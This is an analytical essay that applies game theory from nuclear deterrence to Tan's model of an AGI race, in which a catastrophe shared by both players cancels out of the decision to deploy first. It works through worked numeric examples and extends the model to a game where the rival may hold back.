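# Mutually assured destruction and the AI race: does a catastrophe shared by all players deter anyone?

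## What must be true for mutually assured destruction to deter?

Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, is a standoff in which each of two hostile sides can destroy the other even after being struck first. The standard example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to ruin the other. MAD is one form of deterrence, which means keeping a rival from doing something it is still able to do by making it expect to lose more than it would gain.

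A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war. It usually targets the enemy's nuclear forces, so that they can't be used to retaliate. A second strike is retaliation by forces that survive an attack. In the 1950s many people thought the difference between first and second strikes hardly mattered, because once both powers had the bomb, whichever started a war would be wiped out. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer expressed this view by comparing the two powers to scorpions in a bottle.

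In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued that people should count the weapons that would still work after a surprise attack, not all the weapons on each side. One commentator had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression foolish even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself, he put the chance of one of them surviving at about one in a million.

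### The standoff as a game

The rest of the argument uses terms from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The expected payoff of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a gamble that wins 10 with probability 0.3 and loses 2 with probability 0.7 has an expected payoff of 3 − 1.4 = 1.6. A player's best reply is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. If each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. Neither player can gain by changing course alone, even if both dislike the equilibrium.

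*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses two games that come up constantly in this literature to examine when hostile states cooperate. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately, and each may accuse the other of a serious crime. Each does better by accusing, whatever the other does, so both accuse and serve long sentences that mutual silence would have spared them. The games differ only in which outcome each player likes best.

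| Outcome for one player | Rank in the stag hunt | Rank in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| The player defects, the other holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 |
| The player holds back, the other defects | 4 | 4 |

The stag hunt has a good equilibrium, in which all the hunters stay at their posts, and a bad one, in which they all run, because each hunter does best to do what he expects the others to do. A prisoner's dilemma played only once has just a bad equilibrium, in which both players defect.

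The bottom row matters most for deterrence. Jervis argues that a starving hunter will probably chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends, because a day without food will kill him. A well-fed hunter can wait to see what the others do. Similarly, a state that can survive any surprise attack does not have to react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. In his view, the best arrangement is one where a state suffers little if the other side exploits it but a great deal if cooperation breaks down altogether. He thought mutual deterrence came close to this.

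### When a first strike pays

Suppose that one side is weighing a first strike. With probability p the strike disarms the rival, and the attacker takes a prize worth V. With probability 1 − p enough of the rival's force survives to retaliate, and the attacker suffers a loss D. Mounting the attack costs I in either case. The expected payoff of striking is

pV − (1 − p)D − I.

If the attacker stays at peace instead, nothing happens, and its payoff is 0. Striking therefore beats peace only if

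V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses this threshold to express the standard logic of MAD. Tan credits the political scientist Robert Powell's work on brinkmanship (1988, 1990) with formalizing that logic.

Let I = 1, D = 20 and V = 4. These numbers, and the results computed from them, are only illustrative. If the strike is likely to disarm the rival (p = 0.8), the prize must exceed 6.25 for an attack to make sense. If the rival has put most of its force out of reach (p = 0.1), the prize must exceed 190. With a prize of 4, the expected payoff of striking is −1.8 in the first case and −18.6 in the second. The attacker is deterred in both cases, but only narrowly in the first.

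Both the cost of war and the safety of the rival's forces hold the attacker back. They are not interchangeable, though. D enters the formula only after multiplication by 1 − p, the chance that retaliation comes at all. Doubling D to 40 at p = 0.8 lifts the required prize from 6.25 to 11.25, which is a modest return on twice the devastation. At p = 0.95 a prize of 4 would tempt the attacker unless war cost it more than 56, against a mere 11 at p = 0.8. And if p = 1 the threshold is simply I, and D could be as large as anyone likes without making a difference. (All this assumes that a successful strike costs the attacker nothing beyond I, which leaves out fallout and nuclear winter.)

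### What the threat of retaliation needs

Keeping p low is hard. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without disastrous accidents. It must survive the enemy's attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters. It must clear all six hurdles to deter an attack. If a weapon had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five, and those chances were independent, it would destroy its target about one time in three.

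Meeting one requirement often makes another harder to meet. Submarines hide well, but orders may not get through to them. Small missiles are easier to move and disperse but carry fewer decoys for getting past defences. Simply buying more bombers doesn't solve the problem either. Wohlstetter estimated that a missile costing sixteen million dollars could destroy a squadron costing perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for missiles that malfunction or miss, the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

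In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compares the two sides to gunfighters in the Old West. Either man could kill the other with a revolver, but it was not certain that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first. If both were sure of living long enough to return fire accurately, they would have little reason to draw early.

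Schelling accepts the uncomfortable consequence that weapons that can only kill civilians are, in his sense, defensive, because they cannot disarm the enemy and so give their owner no motive to start a war. Accurate missiles aimed at other missiles do provide such a motive. On this view, measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before they protect people. The number of weapons a country has can also be misleading, since 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

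Even if the forces survive, the government may not use them. Destroying someone else's cities won't save its own, so a rival might gamble that it won't retaliate. This doubt reduces the attacker's expected losses from striking, just as vulnerable forces do. In the running example, suppose the attacker thinks there is only an even chance that surviving forces will be used. At p = 0.8, the payoff of striking rises from −1.8 to 0.2, which makes the attack worthwhile. At p = 0.1, the payoff is still −9.6. A less than fully credible threat can therefore be enough for a state with a very secure force, but not for one with an exposed force.

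Schelling's partial answer to the problem of credibility was "the threat that leaves something to chance." Governments do not fully control what happens in a crisis. They decide on incomplete evidence, delegate authority, misread each other and sometimes panic. A state deeply involved in a conflict may therefore be unable to stay out of a larger war, even if it would prefer to. Its rival then faces a real risk of war even if it doubts the state's resolve. But the lack of control that makes the threat believable also makes an accidental war more likely.

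Retaliation also requires the victim to know who attacked. The formula assumes that the side that strikes is the side that suffers D. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on how, with three or more nuclear powers, a mischievous third party could provoke a war between two others through an attack of uncertain origin. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous can ignore D. Holding back also no longer protects an innocent state that expects to be blamed.

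Finally, the formula gives peace a payoff of zero, but real governments have seen it as worse than that. Wohlstetter called deterrence a matter of comparative risks. He noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, so its leaders might one day judge a limited nuclear loss to be survivable. If the alternative was defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt in its satellite states that could spread to Russia itself, a surprise attack could be the smaller risk. In the example at p = 0.8, striking has an expected payoff of −1.8, so a government that expected to lose 3 by keeping the peace would strike, and by its own estimates would be right to. At p = 0.1, it would strike only if it expected to lose more than 18.6 by keeping the peace, and few governments are that desperate.

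### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Peace can also fail because one side fears that the other is about to attack, and each side can cause this fear without wanting to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fear could trap two rational players. As a chapter of his book, the paper opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he believes that the other is about to, and the other may be about to for the same reason.

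Take the extreme case first. A side is certain that its rival will attack, and that the attack will cost it D. Waiting is now worth −D instead of 0. Striking first is still worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. Subtract the value of waiting, and the advantage of striking is

p(V + D) − I.

In the running example this is 18.2 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.1, where a first strike had looked irrational, it is 1.4, so the side strikes there as well. The expected payoff of attacking is unchanged (still −1.8 at p = 0.8), but the alternative is now −20.

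A larger D also makes striking more attractive here, whereas it made striking less attractive in the threshold for a first strike out of a secure peace. This is because the worse the coming blow, the more a chance of preventing it is worth. If D doubles to 40, the advantage of striking first at p = 0.8 rises from 18.2 to 34.2.

Certainty of attack is rare, of course. Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, also then at RAND, dealt with the cases in between. Let q be the probability that a side assigns to an attack by its rival. Ellsberg asked how high q must be before striking becomes better than waiting, and called the answer the critical risk. It equals

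(value of peace − value of striking first) / (value of peace − value of being the victim).

With the same numbers, the critical risk is 1.8 / 20, or 9 per cent, at p = 0.8, and 18.6 / 20, or 93 per cent, at p = 0.1. A side that faces a vulnerable rival would thus prefer war as soon as it thought there was a one-in-ten chance of being attacked, while a side whose rival has secure forces would have to be nearly sure. Ellsberg worried that any warning system occasionally produces alarming but ambiguous signals, and that a rational government with a low critical risk might go to war over one of them.

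How much would a more terrible war help? Very little, it turns out. Raise D tenfold, from 20 to 200, and the critical risk at p = 0.8 goes from 9 per cent to about 19. However large D becomes, it never reaches 20 per cent. The reason is visible if one writes out the whole advantage of striking over waiting:

pV − I + (q − (1 − p))D.

A bigger catastrophe (a larger D) is a reason to wait if the rival is less likely to attack than one's own first strike is to fail, and a reason to strike if the rival's attack is the more likely of the two. If the chances are equal, D does not affect the choice.

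Schelling tried to show that fear of attack could feed on itself among rational players, with each side attacking because it fears that the other, fearing an attack, will strike first. He reported that he could not. In his first model mutual peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. When that chance is 0.2 for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. Their worries about each other's worries do not give them a further reason to attack. When the chance is 0.8 for both, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, and the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides' chances are below 0.5, neither chooses to attack. If even one side's chance is above 0.5, both choose to attack, because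 the other side attacks in self-defence and the first side knows that it will.

So calculation alone does not turn a small danger into a large one. Either the basic risks are already big enough to justify an attack or they are not. But fear can increase the danger. If fright makes each man in the dark hallway less steady on the trigger, and each can see the other's hand shaking, then both become more likely to shoot.

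Schelling found that warning systems can have the same effect even without nervousness. A system may miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, a setting that reduces one error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival then has good reason to adjust its own system in the same direction. Each side's setting can be a best reply to the other's, even though both sides would be safer if both relaxed. Schelling also showed that two sides equally likely to launch a deliberate attack would prefer having no warning systems to having identical ones. An agreement to relax would be hard to police because much depends on how long a government will wait to be sure, which inspectors cannot see.

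Survivable forces let a government wait before responding to a warning. If it knows its submarines would survive an attack, it doesn't have to launch on a doubtful radar signal. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Survivable forces also make the other side safer. If my forces can survive your first strike, you have little to gain by launching one. That gives me less reason to fear an attack, so you can worry less that I will strike out of fear.

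A state may therefore gain from weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or from paying to strengthen the enemy's defences against one. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

By the same reasoning, weapons that seem to add to deterrence can weaken it. Ellsberg considered a proposal to place unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet attack. A well-planned Soviet first strike would destroy most of them, so they would add little to the retaliation the Soviet Union would face. But the United States could use them all if it struck first, which would make an American first strike more tempting and more damaging to the Soviet Union. In the running example with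 p = 0.8, if the loss from being the victim grows from 20 to 30 while the payoff of striking first stays at −1.8, the critical risk falls from 9 per cent to 6. A smaller chance of an American attack would then be enough to make striking first the better choice for the Soviet Union.

An advantage in striking first does not always lead to war. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that remain completely stable even though the side that strikes first does better than the side that strikes second, and he identified four general conditions that ensure such stability. He accepted that if war looks likely enough, preemption, which means attacking now because one expects the rival to attack first otherwise, may seem the least of evils, even when the attacker is sure to suffer terrible retaliation. A first-strike advantage becomes dangerous when a government also has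 reason to think that peace will not last.

The horror of nuclear war therefore cannot explain deterrence by itself. A government that waits in a secure peace and one that shoots because it expects to be hit both face the same loss of 20. MAD deters when both sides can safely wait. Each side must have forces that would survive an attack and make it ruinous for the attacker. If waiting is unsafe, the prospect of a more destructive war only gives a frightened government more reason to strike first.

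## Why would a catastrophe shared by everyone drop out of the decision to race?

In a secure nuclear peace, a state that holds back keeps its cities, but holding back in a race to build advanced AI may not protect anyone. If a rival deploys a system that nobody can control, the damage could reach everyone, including those who refused to build one. Tan, an associate professor of finance at the American University of the Middle East, published a model of this situation in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task. Tan concludes that the size of the possible catastrophe has no effect on whether they race.

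### Races between firms

Economists have studied similar races for decades, mostly between companies and for smaller stakes. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, asked when two firms would adopt a new technology. If the first to adopt gains an advantage, each firm wants to move just before the other, so adoption happens earlier and earlier. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, explain that the leader ends up entering much earlier than a monopolist would and loses all the extra profit from being first, so it does no better than the follower. Fudenberg and Tirole also found an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, but only if there is little to gain from preemption.

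Other economists studied the value of waiting. A firm that can't undo an investment and doesn't know what it will be worth should often wait, because it can still invest later if things turn out well. Economists call this chance to invest later a real option, by analogy with a stock option, which lets its holder buy a share later at a fixed price.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, working paper 2000, journal version 2002) combined the two ideas. In its model, two firms can invest in research for the same patent. The patent's value rises and falls at random, and neither firm knows when its research will succeed. A firm without a rival would wait past the break-even point, until the project's expected value reached β/(β − 1) times its cost, where β is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate and on how fast and how erratically the patent's value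 grows. If β were 2, the firm would wait until the project's expected value was twice its cost.

A rival threatens that margin. Weeds notes that in the extreme case, where the first mover takes everything, two identical firms would invest as soon as the expected payoff rose barely above zero. *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (Huisman and Kort, 2003) models a market where new technologies keep arriving, so a firm must decide which one to adopt as well as when. Preemption is one possible outcome.

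Even in Weeds's extreme case, the firms' payoffs do not fall below zero, because a firm that loses a patent race gets nothing and would rather have nothing than take a loss. Tan's players cannot choose nothing over a loss.

### What the leader and the follower can expect

In Tan's model the two players are identical, and the game ends when one of them deploys. That player is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost I that it can't recover. With probability π its system proves safe and yields a prize worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. With probability 1 − π the system proves uncontrollable, and each player loses D. The expected payoffs of leading (L) and following (F) are

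L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Tan expects S to be close to zero because he thinks the first safe AGI would let its owner dominate the rival in every field. He includes the full loss D in the follower's payoff because he treats an AGI that escapes control as a global event, which would harm the follower just as much if it had stayed out of the race.

He also lets safety improve with time. If τ is the time spent on safety research and λ the speed at which that research makes progress, then

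π = 1 − e^(−λτ).

A player that deploys immediately, before doing any research, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Research halves the risk at regular intervals, so cutting it from 40 per cent to 20 takes as long as cutting it from 20 to 10. Waiting therefore makes the system safer but also gives the rival time to deploy first.

This example uses the same numbers as the nuclear one: V = 4, I = 1, D = 20 and π = 0.8, with S = 0. These numbers and the results computed from them below are illustrations, not Tan's estimates. Tan reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 per cent, the level assumed here. He also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent.

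With these numbers, the leader expects 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 and the follower expects −4, so leading is better than following even though both expect a loss.

### How the catastrophe cancels

To find the prize at which a player would rather lead, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. This equation, L = F, is the indifference condition:

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D stands on both sides, so it disappears. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Solving what remains for V gives

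V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

This is the preemption threshold, the prize above which leading beats following. It requires S to be below one half, because nobody would pay I to go first if the follower received half the prize or more. In the example, the threshold is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A prize of 4 is well above that, and the advantage of leading, L − F, is 2.2.

Suppose the catastrophe becomes ten times as bad, so that D = 200. The leader now expects −37.8 and the follower −40. Both payoffs are much lower than before, but they still differ by 2.2, and only that difference matters to a player choosing between the two roles.

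Imagine two tenants of the same house, each with an untested furnace in the cellar. Whoever lights a furnace first wins a contract to heat the street, but if it explodes, the house collapses on both of them. A tenant who is sure that her neighbour is about to light his furnace is no safer if she leaves hers unlit, because she loses the contract and is still in the house if his explodes. Whether an explosion would break her leg or kill her therefore makes no difference to her choice.

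The probability of disaster, unlike its size, does affect the decision, but only weakly. The preemption threshold contains π because a dangerous system is less likely to deliver the prize. With a prize of 4 and S = 0, leading beats following whenever π is above 0.25. At an even chance of catastrophe, the leader expects −9 and the follower −10, so each player would still prefer to lead. A player prefers to follow only when the chance of catastrophe passes 75 per cent. Even then, the player is deterred because the prize is too unlikely, and a harmless system that failed just as often would have the same effect.

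This result is a special case of the formula for the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In that formula, the advantage of striking first over waiting is pV − I + (q − (1 − p))D, where q is the chance that the rival attacks and 1 − p is the chance that one's own first strike fails. If the two chances are equal, D drops out. That would be a coincidence in a nuclear crisis, but it follows from the assumptions of Tan's model, where both systems are equally dangerous and the follower therefore runs the same risk as the leader.

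The subtraction removes only what the two payoffs have in common. If the leader alone had to pay for part of the damage, that part would stay in the equation, so Tan proposes private liability as a remedy, along with sharing the prize. If each player believed its own system was safer, D would return as a reason to hurry, an effect Tan calls the saviour premium.

### Why the players don't stop at zero

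A player whose prize has just passed 1.25 might still prefer to wait, since the prize may grow and the system will become safer. The older models of preemption explain why it doesn't. Suppose that the prize is growing and that each player expects the other to deploy when it reaches 4. A player who deploys at 3.9 gets −1.88, whereas one who lets the rival go first gets −4. So it plans to deploy at 3.9. The rival can work this out and plans to deploy at 3.8, and so on down. The undercutting stops at 1.25, because there leading and following are both worth −4. (It also needs a rival that will certainly deploy sooner or later. A rival that might hold back for good would break the chain at its first link.)

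Fudenberg and Tirole described the same equalization, but here it happens at a much lower level. Competition drives the leader's payoff down to the loser's. In a winner-takes-all patent race the loser gets zero, so firms compete away their profits but lose nothing more, but in Tan's race the loser faces a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. At the preemption threshold, the two players together expect to lose 8, although they would have lost nothing if neither had deployed.

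### Three thresholds

Tan compares the preemption threshold with two others. The first comes from asking whether deployment is worth it at all. Let zero stand for a world in which nobody deploys. Then L is above zero when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

This is the survival threshold, which is 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 in the example. Tan calls the range of prizes between 1.25 and 6.25 the suicide region, where leading is better than following but still has a negative expected value. The prize of 4 is in this region. Each player would rather have zero, but if the other is going to deploy, the only options are −1.8 from leading and −4 from following, so leading is in each player's interest.

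The second comparison is with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts the gains and losses of both players. Adding L and F gives

πV − 2(1 − π)D − I.

The follower's share has vanished, because sharing only moves the prize from one player to the other. The catastrophe now counts twice, once for each victim. The planner would deploy only if

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π,

which is 9 / 0.8 = 11.25 in the example. Between 6.25 and 11.25, deployment is a good bet for the leader but a bad one for the two players together. With a prize of 8, for instance, the leader expects 1.4 and the follower −4. This part of the problem has nothing to do with racing. It is the familiar case of a polluter who ignores the harm to the neighbours, and it would arise even if only one player were able to build the system.

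Even the planner's threshold is low, because it counts only the two racers. Suppose eight other countries would also lose 20 each and get no share of the prize. A planner who counted them too would want a prize of at least 51.25.

The thresholds react very differently to the size of the catastrophe. The table keeps the prize at 4 and changes only D.

| D | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
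|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 11 | 0 | −2.2 | 1.25 | 4 | 6.75 |
| 20 | −1.8 | −4 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 200 | −37.8 | −40 | 1.25 | 51.25 | 101.25 |

If there is no catastrophe, all three thresholds are equal. As D grows, the survival threshold rises, the planner's threshold rises twice as fast, and the preemption threshold does not change.

The condition for the suicide region to exist is easy to work out from the two formulas. The survival threshold is higher than the preemption threshold when

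D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

With S = 0, the region exists for any D above zero. With S = 0.4, it would exist only if D were above 10. Proposition 2 of Tan's paper mistakenly gives a different condition, D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I) / (1 − π). When S = 0, that condition determines whether a particular prize is below the survival threshold, not whether the region exists. For a prize of 4, it gives D > 11, which agrees with the table. The error doesn't affect the main result.

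### What a larger catastrophe changes

Tan concludes that a greater catastrophic risk does not deter the race, and that it enlarges the set of conditions under which rational players deploy at a social loss. In the basic model, a larger D raises the upper edge of that set but leaves behaviour unchanged, so more of the deployments that would have happened anyway become harmful in expectation. A player facing a prize of 4 deploys whether D is 0 or 200, although the deployment is worth making only in the first case and is a disaster in expectation in the second.

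If the catastrophe becomes more likely, and not just more damaging, both edges of the region move. At π = 0.5 and D = 20, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2 and the survival threshold from 6.25 to 22. The region still becomes much wider, but players with a prize between 1.25 and 2 would now drop out of the race, so greater danger can deter some players.

The thresholds can also be restated as how safe a system must be before each decision-maker would deploy it. With a prize of 4 and D = 20, a racer who expects the rival to go next needs π to be above 0.25. A developer with no rival needs it to be above 0.875, and the planner needs about 0.93. If λ in Tan's formula for safety research is 0.5 per year, the racer would be willing to deploy after about seven months of research, the lone developer after a little over four years, and the planner after nearly five and a half. Raising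 D to 200 would make the lone developer wait more than eight years but would not change the racer's wait.

Only better safety closes the gap. As π approaches 1, all three thresholds approach the cost I (if the follower still gets nothing), and what is good for the leader is good for everyone. But improving safety takes time, and a player in the race has a reason not to take it. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race merely by persuading people that D is larger than they thought. He also thinks his argument applies outside AI, wherever one party takes most of the prize and everyone shares the harm from failure. His examples are autonomous weapons, putting weapons in space, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study it.

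Nobody has the numbers needed to tell how much of this describes the actual race. Tan's chart of the suicide region places the present AGI race inside it, but that is his judgement, since the position depends on how the prize compares with the loss. At the survey's median risk of 5 per cent, a prize of 4 would fall in the region only if the loss, D, were above 56. Most people would put D far above that if the catastrophe were human extinction. If it were a severe but recoverable accident, the race might be unwise for the world and still be worthwhile for the leader.

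### The contrast with mutually assured destruction

With S = 0, the survival threshold has the same formula as the earlier threshold for a nuclear first strike, except that π in the nuclear case is the chance of disarming the rival. The same numbers therefore give 6.25 for both thresholds, and the nuclear attacker and the leader in the AI race both expect −1.8 from acting. A state that refrains from a first strike expects 0, provided that its rival is sure to stay peaceful, so it refrains. But a player in the AI race expects −4 if it lets its rival deploy first, which is worse than −1.8.

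Tan argues that nuclear deterrence and the AI race differ here. A would-be nuclear attacker can avoid the catastrophe by waiting, so a worse catastrophe makes waiting more attractive. Tan writes that the nuclear threshold is proportional to D, the cost of ruin. Strictly, it rises linearly with D but is not proportional to it, because the formula also includes the cost I. His contrast still holds, because the threshold in the AI race does not depend on D.

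Tan made the case to a wider audience in *The Nuclear Fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in January 2026. The article relies less on the cancellation and more on the second strike. Tan calls the time during which one side can act with impunity the "monopolist interval". He puts it at effectively zero for the Cold War, when retaliation would have followed at once, but expects it to be close to endless with AGI. The winner's system could improve itself at machine speed, sabotage the rival's project and lock the rival out of its own networks, leaving it nothing to retaliate with.

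The disarmament and cancellation arguments are separate, and either could be right without the other. If the loser is disarmed, the leader has no retaliation to fear, as in the nuclear formula when p = 1. In the cancellation argument, the leader does fear the catastrophe, which may well happen, but the follower fears it just as much, so it cancels out. This would still hold if the rival kept all its missiles and even a modest share of the prize, as long as it did not use the missiles to punish deployment. If the leader's system were certain to be safe, there would be no shared catastrophe to cancel, but a disarmed loser would still have had good reason to go first.

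The article also adds a motive that is missing from the equations. Tan argues in the Lowy Institute piece that states will race even at a high probability of catastrophe because they regard defeat and the loss of sovereignty as the worse outcome. In the formal model a beaten follower whose rival's system turns out safe simply gets nothing (if S = 0). It does not lose anything it had. To include the fear of defeat, let C be the further loss from coming second to a safe system. The follower's payoff becomes −πC − (1 − π)D, and the advantage of leading becomes

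π(V + C) − I.

The shared catastrophe, D, still cancels, and the incentive to race is stronger. If coming second brings a loss of C = 2, the advantage of racing for a prize of 4 rises from 2.2 to 3.8. A state that expected to lose more than 1.25 by coming second would race even for a worthless prize, just to keep the rival from having it. This version may be more realistic for governments, since few are indifferent to being overtaken by an adversary.

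Tan goes further than the article's equations allow in writing that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, which has become "merely a baseline condition" of the game. The equations justify ignoring how bad the catastrophe would be but not how likely it is, although the difference hardly matters if the prize is large enough.

### A comparison at one moment

Tan describes his model as a continuous-time game in which the value of the prize moves at random. He derives the thresholds, however, from a static comparison of payoffs, using the prize and the probability of safety as they are at one moment. Weeds derived the point at which a lone firm invests from the random movement of the patent's value, so her formula includes the interest rate and the volatility, which Tan's thresholds leave out. His thresholds show which way the incentives point at a given moment, but they can't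 be used to predict a date.

This shortcut probably makes the suicide region look narrower than it is. The survival threshold is only a break-even point, and a developer without a rival would normally want a margin above it before doing something irreversible. The cancellation does not depend on the shortcut, because at any moment both payoffs include the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, however the prize reached its present value.

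More depends on the game ending as soon as someone deploys. In Weeds's model the follower can still invest after the leader has, and may win the patent. In Tan's model the follower can't catch up, repair the damage or punish the leader, so "following" only means living with what the leader has done. The catastrophe therefore cancels when a player compares deploying first with following, because it happens either way. It would count in full if the player compared deploying with a world in which nobody deploys, as it does in the survival threshold. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), both players can pause, and both do so if the perceived harm from a catastrophe is high enough.

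## Does the shared cost still cancel if the rival might hold back?

When S = 0, the same formula determines whether acting is better than nobody acting, both for a nuclear power and for an AI developer. Tan finds a contrast between them only because he expects the nuclear rival to hold back and the AI rival to deploy.

One can also swap the expectations. The table gives the prize that would make acting first worthwhile in each of the four cases, with I = 1, D = 20 and a 0.8 chance that the strike disarms the enemy or that the AI system is safe.

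| | Rival certain to hold back | Rival certain to act |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike | 6.25 | 0 (any prize will do) |
| AI deployment | 6.25 | 1.25 |

Tan compares a nuclear power whose rival holds back (the left-hand column) with an AI developer whose rival goes ahead (the right-hand column). If both face a rival that holds back, their incentives are the same. If both face a rival that goes ahead, the nuclear power has more reason to move first, because striking first may save it from the loss (the reciprocal fear of surprise attack), whereas deploying first doesn't save an AI developer from anything.

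Real governments and companies are somewhere between the two columns. They think that a rival may hold back but can't be sure of it.

### Deploying or holding back

We can see what happens in between by turning the running example (V = 4, I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0) into a game. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to deploy or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one deploys, it gets the leader's payoff and the other gets the follower's. If both deploy, each is equally likely to lead, and only the leader bears I. Tan's paper contains no such game, and the results below are only illustrations.

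| Outcome for one player | D = 8 | D = 20 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The player deploys, the rival holds back | 0.6 | −1.8 | −37.8 |
| Both deploy | −0.5 | −2.9 | −38.9 |
| The player holds back, the rival deploys | −1.6 | −4 | −40 |

With D = 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Deploying is better by 0.6 if the rival holds back and by 1.1 if the rival deploys, so both deploy and each gets −0.5 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. With D = 20, it is a stag hunt. Deploying is still better by 1.1 if the rival deploys, but it is now worse by 1.8 if the rival holds back, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

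The switch comes at D = 11, where a player who deploys alone just breaks even. (Below D = 5.5 there is no dilemma either, since both players would rather race than have nobody deploy.)

Tan's cancellation appears in the last two rows of the table. They differ by 1.1 in every column, so a player who knows that its rival will deploy can ignore the size of the catastrophe. The shared cost does not cancel in the first two rows, because a player who holds back against a rival that also holds back avoids the catastrophe altogether.

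### How sure does a player have to be?

Let r be the probability that the rival holds back. The advantage of deploying over holding back is then

(πV − I)(1 + r)/2 − r(1 − π)D.

D is always multiplied by r, so it drops out if r is exactly zero. For any other value of r, a larger D is a reason to wait. Tan's result is therefore correct for a player who is certain its rival won't hold back, and it weakens steadily as that certainty falls.

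Setting the expression to zero gives the confidence at which a player would be indifferent:

r = (πV − I) / (2(1 − π)D − (πV − I)).

At D = 11, a player would have to be certain that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. At D = 20 it needs to think this at least 38 per cent likely, at D = 40 about 16 per cent, and at D = 200 only 3 per cent. A player with no idea what its rival will do, who puts the chance at one half, would hold back whenever D is above 16.5. In this sense a worse catastrophe does deter, because a player needs less confidence that its rival will hold back.

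Mutual fear also does not easily escalate here, much as Schelling found for surprise attack. Suppose each side has a known chance of deploying recklessly, whatever its interests. With D = 20, two sensible players can both hold back as long as that chance is below 62 per cent.

Tan is still right that mutual deployment remains an equilibrium however large D becomes. The required confidence falls towards zero as D grows but never reaches it, so two players who are each convinced that the other will deploy will race towards a catastrophe of any size.

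The figures also depend on the assumption that a coin toss decides who wins when both players try to deploy. If a player could instead be sure of beating a rival who was also trying, deploying first would be worth more, and the required confidence would rise to 55 per cent at D = 20 and 5.5 per cent at D = 200. The boundary at D = 11 would not move, because it applies to a rival who isn't trying to deploy.

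### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, presents a model with the same structure, but the choice is about speed. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a cost c when AGI arrives, which represents loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

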